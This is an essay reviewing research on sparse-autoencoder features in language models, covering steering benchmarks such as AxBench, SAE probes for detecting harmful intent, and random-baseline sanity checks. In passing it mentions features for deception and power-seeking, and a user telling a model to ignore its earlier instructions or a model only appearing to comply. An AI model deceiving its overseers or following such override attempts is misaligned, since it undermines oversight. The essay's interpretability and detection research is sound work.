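The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Suppose a layer has two activations, (3, 4), and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activations exactly from 3 units of (1, 0) and 4 units of (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ. It could also rebuild them exactly from 5 units of (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature.

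This procedure produces features without labels. Researchers add the labels afterwards, usually by having an AI model read the texts on which a feature is most active and describe what those texts have in common.

To steer with feature j, researchers replace its strength with a chosen value α, a technique called clamping. If they also keep whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, most of the terms cancel and the new activations are

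x_new = x + (α − fⱼ(x)) · dⱼ.

Clamping the feature in the example at 10 instead of 5 moves the activations from (3, 4) to (6, 8). Other studies add a fixed amount of dⱼ, however active the feature already is. Either way, the SAE provides a direction and a label used to predict what steering along it will do. Simpler methods can also find a direction for a concept, and prompting doesn't need one. An SAE is therefore worth using for steering only if its directions and labels compare well with these alternatives.

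### The early demonstrations

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for errors in code, and for several safety concerns, such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy.

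The researchers then clamped individual features at, for example, five or ten times their highest normal strength. They called this steering "remarkably effective", and wrote in the abstract that it changed the model's behaviour "in ways consistent with their interpretations". For a short time, the public could talk to a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Its replies began to focus on the bridge, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*.

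The steering demonstrations were better evidence than a label alone. A feature may be active on texts about bridges for some incidental reason, but if raising it makes the model write about the bridge, the feature has a causal effect. The demonstrations still covered only chosen examples. Templeton and colleagues said that they had selected their four introductory features for being easy to interpret and that these were not representative. The demonstrations included no success rate over a list of concepts fixed in advance, and no scores for other ways of producing the same behaviour on the same concepts. An instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply would presumably have worked too. The researchers described their work on safety-related features as very preliminary and said that the field lacked rigorous methods for checking whether features capture a model's computations.

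The Hugging Face user dlouapre tried to reproduce the demonstration with the Eiffel Tower and an open Llama model, and found it difficult. Only a narrow range of steering strengths worked, and a strength that suited one prompt often did not suit another. Raising several Eiffel Tower features together was barely better than raising one good one. The write-up concludes that "prompting is still king".

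### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison. They tested a range of methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, with 2 and 9 billion weights, at two layers of each, using 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google had released for these models, so each concept already had a feature that was supposed to represent it. This should have helped the SAEs, although any wrong labels would have lowered their scores.

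In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction while the method under test tries to bring the concept into the answer. An AI judge rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three scales: whether it contains the concept, whether it addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

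and is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.33. The formula suits steering because the two usual failures, ignoring the concept and repeating it until the answer is useless, both get nothing.

For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had another language model write an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, and put it before the user's instruction. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights, here on texts containing the concept. Difference-in-means steers with a direction calculated by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a direction from labelled examples.

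They also tested detection, in which a method scores texts for the presence of a concept. A language model wrote the texts, some with each concept and some without. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer, mostly taken from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, the benchmark's public results page.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
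| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs. Even difference-in-means, which needs only two averages and a subtraction, outscored the SAEs overall, though only slightly at the later layer of the larger model (0.158 against 0.140). No method came close to the maximum score of 2, and prompting averaged about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger.

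The two SAE rows differ in how the researchers picked the feature. For the second, they ignored the published labels and used labelled texts to find the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so many published labels must have been poor guides to what the features detect, or at least not the best available. A bag-of-words classifier, which looks only at which words occur in a text, did almost as well, at 0.914. The features chosen this way were better at detecting concepts but no better at steering the model. Linear probes had almost the best detection score but the lowest steering score in the table, so the direction that best separates texts with and without a concept need not be one that makes a model write about it.

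AxBench strongly supports the claim in its subtitle, that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", within the scope it tested, which was two models from one family, one collection of SAEs and one feature per concept. It also tested a fairly easy form of control, putting a concept into an answer, and did not focus on the features for deception and power-seeking that had made SAEs interesting for safety.

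### Choosing features by what they do to the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. Features are usually labeled by the texts that activate them, but these labels may not describe how amplifying a feature changes the model's output. The researchers cite a study of social bias that Anthropic published in October 2024 as an earlier warning of this problem.

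The study distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model was strongly active on the word "primary". Raising its activation moderately had no visible effect, and raising it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 hardly responded to its associated words in the input, but raising its activation produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

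To find output features, Arad and colleagues first project a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. They then feed the model the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature turned far up. They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens among the model's predictions for the next one and compute

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token.

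The output score is P with the feature raised minus P without it. If "hair" goes from very unlikely to the most likely next word, with a probability of 80%, the score is about 0.8. Calculating it takes one model run per feature and no labelled data. High output scores occurred mostly in later layers, and few features had high scores for both input and output.

In their own test, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of associated tokens in the generated texts from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random changed little. The test is partly circular, because it counts the same 20 tokens whose probability determines the output score. The researchers' results on AxBench, with the larger Gemma model, are more independent:

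| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The abstract claims a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs "competitive with supervised methods". That figure compares the filtered features with AxBench's original scores. In the researchers' own rerun, the features already scored higher than in AxBench before any filtering, and the filter then improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

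They suggest that different instructions or an unstable AI judge may explain why their unfiltered scores were higher. They did use a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but there is another likely cause. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean. Imagine one answer that ignores the concept (ratings of 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency) and another that ignores the instruction (2, 0 and 2). AxBench would score both answers 0, for an average of 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. This order of calculation can never lower the result, so the scores from the two studies do not belong on the same scale. The comparison with ReFT-r1 and LoRA is unreliable for that reason. (The paper also says that SAEs reached 90.7%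 of the best comparable method at layer 20. That is their percentage of LoRA's score. Against ReFT-r1, which scored higher, it is 86.7%.)

The filter removes concepts that steer badly from the average rather than finding better features for them. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained, but we can calculate an upper limit from the table because scores can't be negative. At layer 20, the average score was 0.293 across all concepts and 0.546 across those that passed the filter. If a share c of the concepts passed, they contributed c × 0.546 to the overall average, so c was at most 54%. The filter therefore removed at least 46% of the concepts, while prompting's score of 1.075 covered all 500. The public leaderboard nevertheless lists the filtered result among scores it describes as based on 500 concepts.

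The study shows that researchers can predict, with little compute, whether a feature is likely to work for steering before they try it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) later proposed predicting a feature's steering ability from its geometry. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared existing ways of ranking features on three tasks and found that none improved steadily as more of the top-ranked features were used together. Some highly ranked features had little effect or a harmful one, so the problem of choosing features remains unsolved.

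### New labels for selected features

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) offered what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*, whose subtitle states that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They suspected that the published labels were at fault and replaced them with labels from human data.

They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, whose users had tagged them with topics such as "baseball". For every feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They then scored how well each feature predicted each tag with a weighted version of the F1 score, a standard measure of classification:

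2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN).

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature identified, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of untagged posts it flagged. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With the researchers' settings, it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. If a feature finds 60 of 100 baseball posts and wrongly flags 20 others, its ordinary F1 score is 0.67, but its weighted score is 0.33. The procedure therefore favours features that are rarely very active on the wrong posts.

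Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags found on fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score as defined by Arad and colleagues, then kept the 50 best feature-label pairs. They tuned these settings on one layer and seven forums, and held back a second layer and four other forums to check that the method worked there too.

On several forums, the selected features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. On the concept rating alone, they mostly closed the gap with prompting, but their overall scores were still lower than prompting's, as the researchers acknowledge.

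The remaining gap must therefore come mainly from answers that are less fluent or ignore the instruction. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a raised "China" feature was asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It recommended sights in Beijing and scored 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction. In another, a model with a raised "alcohol" feature was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly but added a reminder to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5.

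#### Does the rebuttal reach AxBench's claim?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that they chose a steering strength for each pair, whereas Wu and colleagues used a single strength for all features. This is wrong about Wu and colleagues, who, according to the AxBench paper, chose the strength separately for each concept, using five instructions to pick it and another five to score it. Arad and colleagues, who followed the AxBench procedure, did the same. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, with 20 instructions per pair and repeated splits, but this can account for little of the improvement, because when they reran 100 random features with the features' published labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's.

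The improvement must then come from the new labels, the selection of features, or both. In a further experiment, Jørgensen and Hansen restored the old published labels to the features their procedure had selected, and found that these features still steered better than random ones. Part of the gain therefore comes from selecting features that already steer well, rather than from better labels.

This selection limits the rebuttal just as the filter limits the study by Arad and colleagues. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, so 50 is about 0.04% of them. AxBench started from a list of concepts and measured how well each method could produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features and kept the pairs that matched best. They show that some features in a dictionary steer well and have accurate labels. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs one of those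 features to represent it, and the study doesn't estimate how often one would.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new labels. They did rerun prompting, which scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, possibly because a one-word tag is easier for the model to interpret. LoRA might well have improved too. They argue that easier labels cannot fully explain the results, since the features caught up with prompting on the concept rating even though both used the same labels. That is a fair point about the features, but LoRA's score with the new labels is still unknown.

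Other evidence suggests that AxBench may underrate SAEs somewhat. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers in which steering had plainly worked but the AI judge gave a score of 0 for the concept. In one, raising a "Spain" feature made the model add a Spanish comment to some code. In another, raising a "cavalry" feature made it turn a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. A strict judge probably lowers scores for SAEs more than for prompting, since a prompted model has the concept's label in its prompt and can use the exact word, while a steered model is given only a direction. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates rated some answers more generously than the AI judge did, but the researchers found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

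The rebuttal is also limited to Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen tried their procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs and report that they could not steer that model well.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers have trained these models to follow instructions but not to respond sensibly to a distorted layer of activations. They describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage" to the model, and therefore expect it to be less useful in production.

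Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the steering is for. For someone who wants a model to write about baseball, it does not matter why prompting works so well. Prompting is the established method and requires almost no resources, so a new technique has to beat it to be worth adopting. If developers could exclude a rival method because it had benefited from earlier training, almost no established method would qualify as a baseline.

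The objection to using prompting as a baseline is stronger when SAEs serve as a research tool. A researcher may raise a feature to check whether the direction has the effect its label predicts, and prompting cannot test that. Difference-in-means is a closer comparison because it changes activations in the same way. AxBench's SAEs also scored lower than difference-in-means, 0.165 against 0.239, but difference-in-means had labelled examples of the concept, which the SAEs did not have. Working without labelled examples is an advantage for a researcher who does not yet know which concepts to look for, and steering scores do not measure it.

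For safety, the interesting cases are those where prompting is unreliable, such as when a user tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions or when the model only appears to comply. Steering could be valuable there even if it scores lower on ordinary requests, but neither AxBench nor the two replies tested such cases. Steering would also need to work consistently across inputs, which is a separate difficulty for all methods that add a direction to the activations.

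A steering method can compete with prompting even when the model has been trained to follow instructions. Stanford NLP's public leaderboard lists HyperSteer, a later supervised method, ahead of prompting in both settings where it has a score: 0.742 against 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.091 against 1.075 on the larger. The margins are tiny, and HyperSteer has no score in two other settings. But HyperSteer, like SAE steering, works by changing activations, so the advantage prompting gets from instruction training cannot fully explain the weak results of SAEs.

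### Which claims survive

The claim that some SAE features steer a model in the way their labels predict has held up in every test so far. Templeton and colleagues showed this for chosen features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and both replies to AxBench used systematic methods to show it in Gemma-2. The claim concerns what a dictionary contains, and AxBench did not contradict it.

Wu and colleagues showed that a person who picks a concept from the published list and raises the matching feature will usually get worse results than by writing a prompt. The replies narrow their broader conclusion about SAEs, since features that researchers select for their effect or relabel with human data do considerably better than AxBench's average. But prompting remained ahead in every comparison with SAEs, and the replies do not overturn the conclusion for concepts chosen in advance. To challenge it for those concepts,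 researchers would have to fix the list before looking at any features, run all the methods on the same labels with the same judge, and give the SAE a zero for each concept that has no matching feature.

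## Sparse-autoencoder features as detectors, and what the metrics certify

SAE features that are active on deceptive or harmful text might also be useful for detecting it, without any steering. Probes trained directly on activations already do this, and in AxBench a linear probe detected concepts slightly better than SAE features chosen with labelled data. SAE features are therefore worth using as detectors only if they improve on ordinary probes in some settings, perhaps where labelled examples are few or unreliable.

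### How an SAE probe works

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B fits about 3,500 weights, one for each activation in the layer. With a few dozen labelled texts, many sets of weights will separate the positive examples from the negative ones, and most of them exploit accidents of the sample. An SAE probe has fewer options. It passes the activations through the SAE's encoder and computes, for each feature i,

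difference = |average of fᵢ over positive texts − average of fᵢ over negative texts|.

The probe keeps the k features whose average strengths differ most between the two classes and fits one weight to each. Suppose three features have average strengths of 6, 3 and 0 on spam, and 1, 2.5 and 4 on ordinary messages. The differences are 5, 0.5 and 4, so with k = 2 the probe drops the second feature.

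If the features correspond to real concepts, a probe restricted to 16 of them is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data. But it also has less information, because the SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly and the probe ignores most of the features.

### Early results in favour

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations. They used one dataset and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

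Two other researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, tested SAE probes on more than 60 datasets in a post originally titled *SAE Probing: What Is It Good For? Absolutely Something!* Across datasets and training sizes, SAE probes beat the best of five baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, they won on more than 40% of the datasets. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

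The post used test scores to identify the 27% of cases where the method won, but a practitioner has to choose a method before seeing those scores. The method could be valuable to someone who knew in advance when to use it.

### A test of what SAE probes add

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, expanded the post into a full study and built this choice into the test. They collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, the test runs as follows:

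1. Train five kinds of baseline on the activations, including logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and a small neural network, and try ten settings for each.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training, and record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Add SAE probes to the list of candidates, pick again by validation score, and record the new choice's test score.
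4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The result is the value of having SAE probes available, and it can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data. If the SAE probe had scored 0.88 on the validation data, the practitioner would have used the baseline, and the difference would be zero.

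With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. On the other 99 tasks it picked an ordinary probe, so including SAE probes changed nothing, and the whole drop came from the 14 tasks where an SAE probe had looked best. The researchers expected no gain under these easy conditions because an ordinary probe has plenty of data.

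Two of their choices may have biased the comparison, in opposite directions. They took all activations from layer 20 because the baselines did best there, although some concepts may have clearer SAE features in other layers. They also chose the SAEs and the number of features to keep partly by average scores on the test data, which favours the SAE probes.

### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

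The researchers then created four conditions in which they thought SAE probes should help.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Selection test | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Selection test | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
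| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The selection test needs validation data that resemble the test data. Flipped labels and shifted texts violate that requirement, so for those conditions the researchers compared one SAE method directly with one non-SAE method. In the first two conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, so the lack of improvement was not due to SAE probes never being selected. The core results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

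The label-noise result reverses the most promising finding in the post. The study used more datasets and a different SAE, and it averaged score differences, whereas the post counted wins. It is unclear which of these changes removed the advantage.

The failures under distribution shift are easier to explain. One task is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single feature did this in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. When they translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Someone who relied on its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected this.

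In their post, Kantamneni and Engels had attributed similar failures to the mostly English text on which Google had trained these SAEs. Part of the weakness may therefore come from these particular SAEs rather than from the method. The researchers also checked whether the SAE probes relied on irrelevant features. Removing features that another AI model had classified as irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one shifted dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

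#### Better baselines for whole texts

Bricken and colleagues had obtained their positive result with a different kind of probe, which used every token of a text. For each feature, they took the highest strength it reached anywhere in the text, and for the baseline they took the highest value of each raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline worked poorly. A single raw activation rarely stands for one concept, so its highest value means little.

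They replaced it with a probe that learns which tokens matter. Let xₜ be the activations at token t, and let q and v be two fitted lists of weights. The probe's score is

sum over tokens t of aₜ · (v · xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / (sum over tokens s of exp(q · xₛ)).

The weights q determine how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe detects in it. If a text has two tokens with q · xₜ equal to 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the weight in the score and the second gets 12%.

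When SAE probes and baselines both used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used every token and the baselines still used only the last. Adding the new baseline, and letting both methods use either the last token or every token, lowered it to 8.7%. The paper describes 60 datasets, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, and no other total up to 60 fits all three. If the total was 46, the apparent advantage came from eight datasets, and the better baseline removed five of them.

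Kantamneni and colleagues added a note to their original post saying that their results were "now substantially more negative" and that SAE probes were not a useful addition to the toolkit. They do not rule out improvements, and they mention a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which modified SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related data. However, those probes used whole texts, while the baselines used one token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one of the modifications, reducing each feature to on or off, and found no significant difference. They also compared eight SAE designs released over about 14 months. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

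### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, in which they trained probes to detect harmful intent and tested them on data that differed from the training data. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that had an objective measure, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They reasoned that a probe using only a few SAE features should be less likely to rely on accidental correlations.

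SAE probes did not match an ordinary linear probe even on the shifted data, though the best single-feature probe came close in some cases. Smith and colleagues had not expected the linear probe to hold up so well, and they cautioned that the result may not apply to every kind of shift. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which is not one of the main claims about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, he argued, which broke activations down completely into concepts people can understand, might not produce detectors that generalise better than linear probes. He thought the argument for the hypothesis tested had been weak from the start, because someone with labelled examples of harmful intent can fit a probe to exactly that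 concept, whereas SAE training does not use information about what people will want to detect.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both negative studies, replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and other known defects of SAEs, not this experiment alone. He would have accepted SAE probes that came close to the linear probe. He took a clear gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAE was poor.

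Marks's objection limits what we can conclude from the result about SAEs as a way of understanding models. It does not weaken the evidence against the claim that SAEs improve detectors, which Bricken and colleagues had reported and the later studies tested. Marks suggested a fairer test of interpretability, in which a person reads the feature descriptions and decides which features the probe may use. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues was similar but used an AI model instead of a person, and its gains were small.

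### Would a random dictionary score as well?

SAE features might be poor detectors of the concepts people choose and still correspond to the concepts the model uses. Researchers use several metrics as evidence of this correspondence, and two studies checked those metrics against null baselines.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) used a language model with random weights as a control and trained SAEs on its activations. By an automatic measure, the features were about as interpretable as those from a trained model. This can happen because a random network still converts the same word into similar numbers each time, so a feature can respond consistently to certain words.

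Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random. They built three null baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine when each feature is active, while the decoder learns the directions.
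- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three metrics besides reconstruction. To measure interpretability, one AI model described each feature in the usual way, and a second used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. Half of the texts activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing measures how well the best feature, or the best five, classify texts by properties such as profession or sentiment.

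Causal editing tests whether editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone. For instance, researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others.

According to the abstract, random baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 to the trained SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 to 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 to 0.72 on causal editing. The detailed results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B show where the sparse probing and causal editing scores come from.

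| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline achieved both headline scores. The frozen decoder supplied the 0.69 for probing and the soft-frozen decoder the 0.73 for causal editing.

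#### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is a weak null because its features can move a long way towards a concept while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues infer that this baseline cannot learn meaningful directions, because they calculate that an arbitrary concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. But the calculation rules out only close alignment with the concept. For example, a feature that starts at (1, 0) and moves to (0.8, 0.6) keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start and reaches 0.6 with a target at (0, 1). In a layer with 2,304 activations, nearly every target is almost at right angles to a random start, with a typical similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would be a great deal of learning.

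The paper's figures suggest that this freedom matters. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681, while fully freezing the same kind of random directions lowered it to 0.562. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since it would never change the target and would always preserve the rest. Measured from that baseline, the fully frozen random directions kept only about 28% of the trained SAE's advantage.

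The same floor makes the results on the other two layers hard to use. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing there, barely better than doing nothing. One frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it still scored 0.485 on causal editing. A close match between random and trained SAEs on these layers therefore mainly shows that the metric could barely separate them.

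The interpretability comparison also depends on the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained version of the same SAE design. In the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The criticism of sparse probing is the best supported. A frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and even a frozen encoder kept 62%. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions to match the overall spread of real activations, so the directions carried some information about the data. Drawing them evenly in all directions lowered the score from 0.692 to 0.669. The researchers attribute the high scores partly to the size of the dictionary. If one random feature in 10,000 separated two topics well, a dictionary of 73,728 would contain about seven such features, and the metric uses only the best one.

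The word "match" is also too strong for the statistical results. Across two SAE designs, three layers and five versions of the baselines, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The gap was not significant in the other 19 of the 60 comparisons, which is nearly a third, although the paper says roughly a quarter. With only three training runs per version, a gap that is not significant may still be real.

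### A follow-up that narrowed its own claim

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they had chosen. The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance, "showing that they fail at their core task". It concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. A summary posted with the paper described SAEs as barely better than random baselines.

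The abstract on the ICML 2026 conference page limits the recovery figure to three of four SAE designs, which found 7–9% of the features. It also draws a different conclusion, that current metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Both versions report the same scores for the random baselines. The later paper presents its findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

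The exception was TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. It recovered the synthetic features much better than the others, but on real activations its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore call its success an artefact of the simplified data. If success on those data does not carry over to language models, the failures of the other three designs may not either. They reply that a more realistic setting would only be harder, which is plausible, but their synthetic test did not measure this.

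The narrower claim is better supported, so anyone who proposes a new SAE design should train the three baselines on the same data, repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately. For causal editing, it would also help to report the score of an edit that does nothing.

### When the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), published in the same month as the sanity checks, introduced a larger and more realistic synthetic test. It has 16,384 features that share 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. To produce each set of activations, the program selects the active features, gives each a strength, and adds up their true directions weighted by strength, as an SAE's decoder does. About 34 features are active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, in which a feature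 for golden retrievers, for example, could be active only when the feature for dogs was.

The data therefore satisfy both hypotheses that SAEs depend on, but no SAE design recovered the features perfectly. The researchers matched each SAE feature to the most similar true feature and used the SAE feature to predict when the true one was active. The best design had an average F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, scored 0.974.

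That gap bears on one possible defence of SAEs in the dispute about harmful intent, which is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent for them to find. In the synthetic test, every target was a true feature by construction, and labelled probes still did better than SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs did worse because of how they are designed and trained, not because the assumption that concepts are directions is wrong.

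The benchmark also shows that better reconstruction does not necessarily mean better features. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activations from the first part of the dictionary alone as well as from the whole, found the best features despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor features. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while its features became less accurate. Selecting designs by explained variance would therefore have favored matching pursuit even as its features got worse. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, reaches a compatible result by mathematical analysis, finding that standard SAEs generally shrink or lose the true features except in extreme cases.

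The F1 score of 0.88 and the recovery rate of 9% measure different things. The SAEs in SynthSAEBench had 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, so at least 12,288 true features had no SAE feature of their own. The F1 score does not penalise those omissions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose to use too few SAE features because they expect SAEs for real language models to have too few as well.

Rankings of designs are also uncertain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, using different training settings and a different measure of similarity, TopK was far ahead and Matryoshka came last. The SynthSAEBench paper acknowledges that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap, and it recommends using synthetic tests alongside tests on real models.

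### Finding concepts nobody specified

Because SAEs need no labels, they could still help researchers find things they did not know to look for. Peng and colleagues (2025) defend this use in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Nanda also said in his exchange with Marks that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

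In the same study that found SAE probes unhelpful, Kantamneni and colleagues examined the features that best separated the two classes in each dataset. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a detector could score well on this dataset without learning anything about style.

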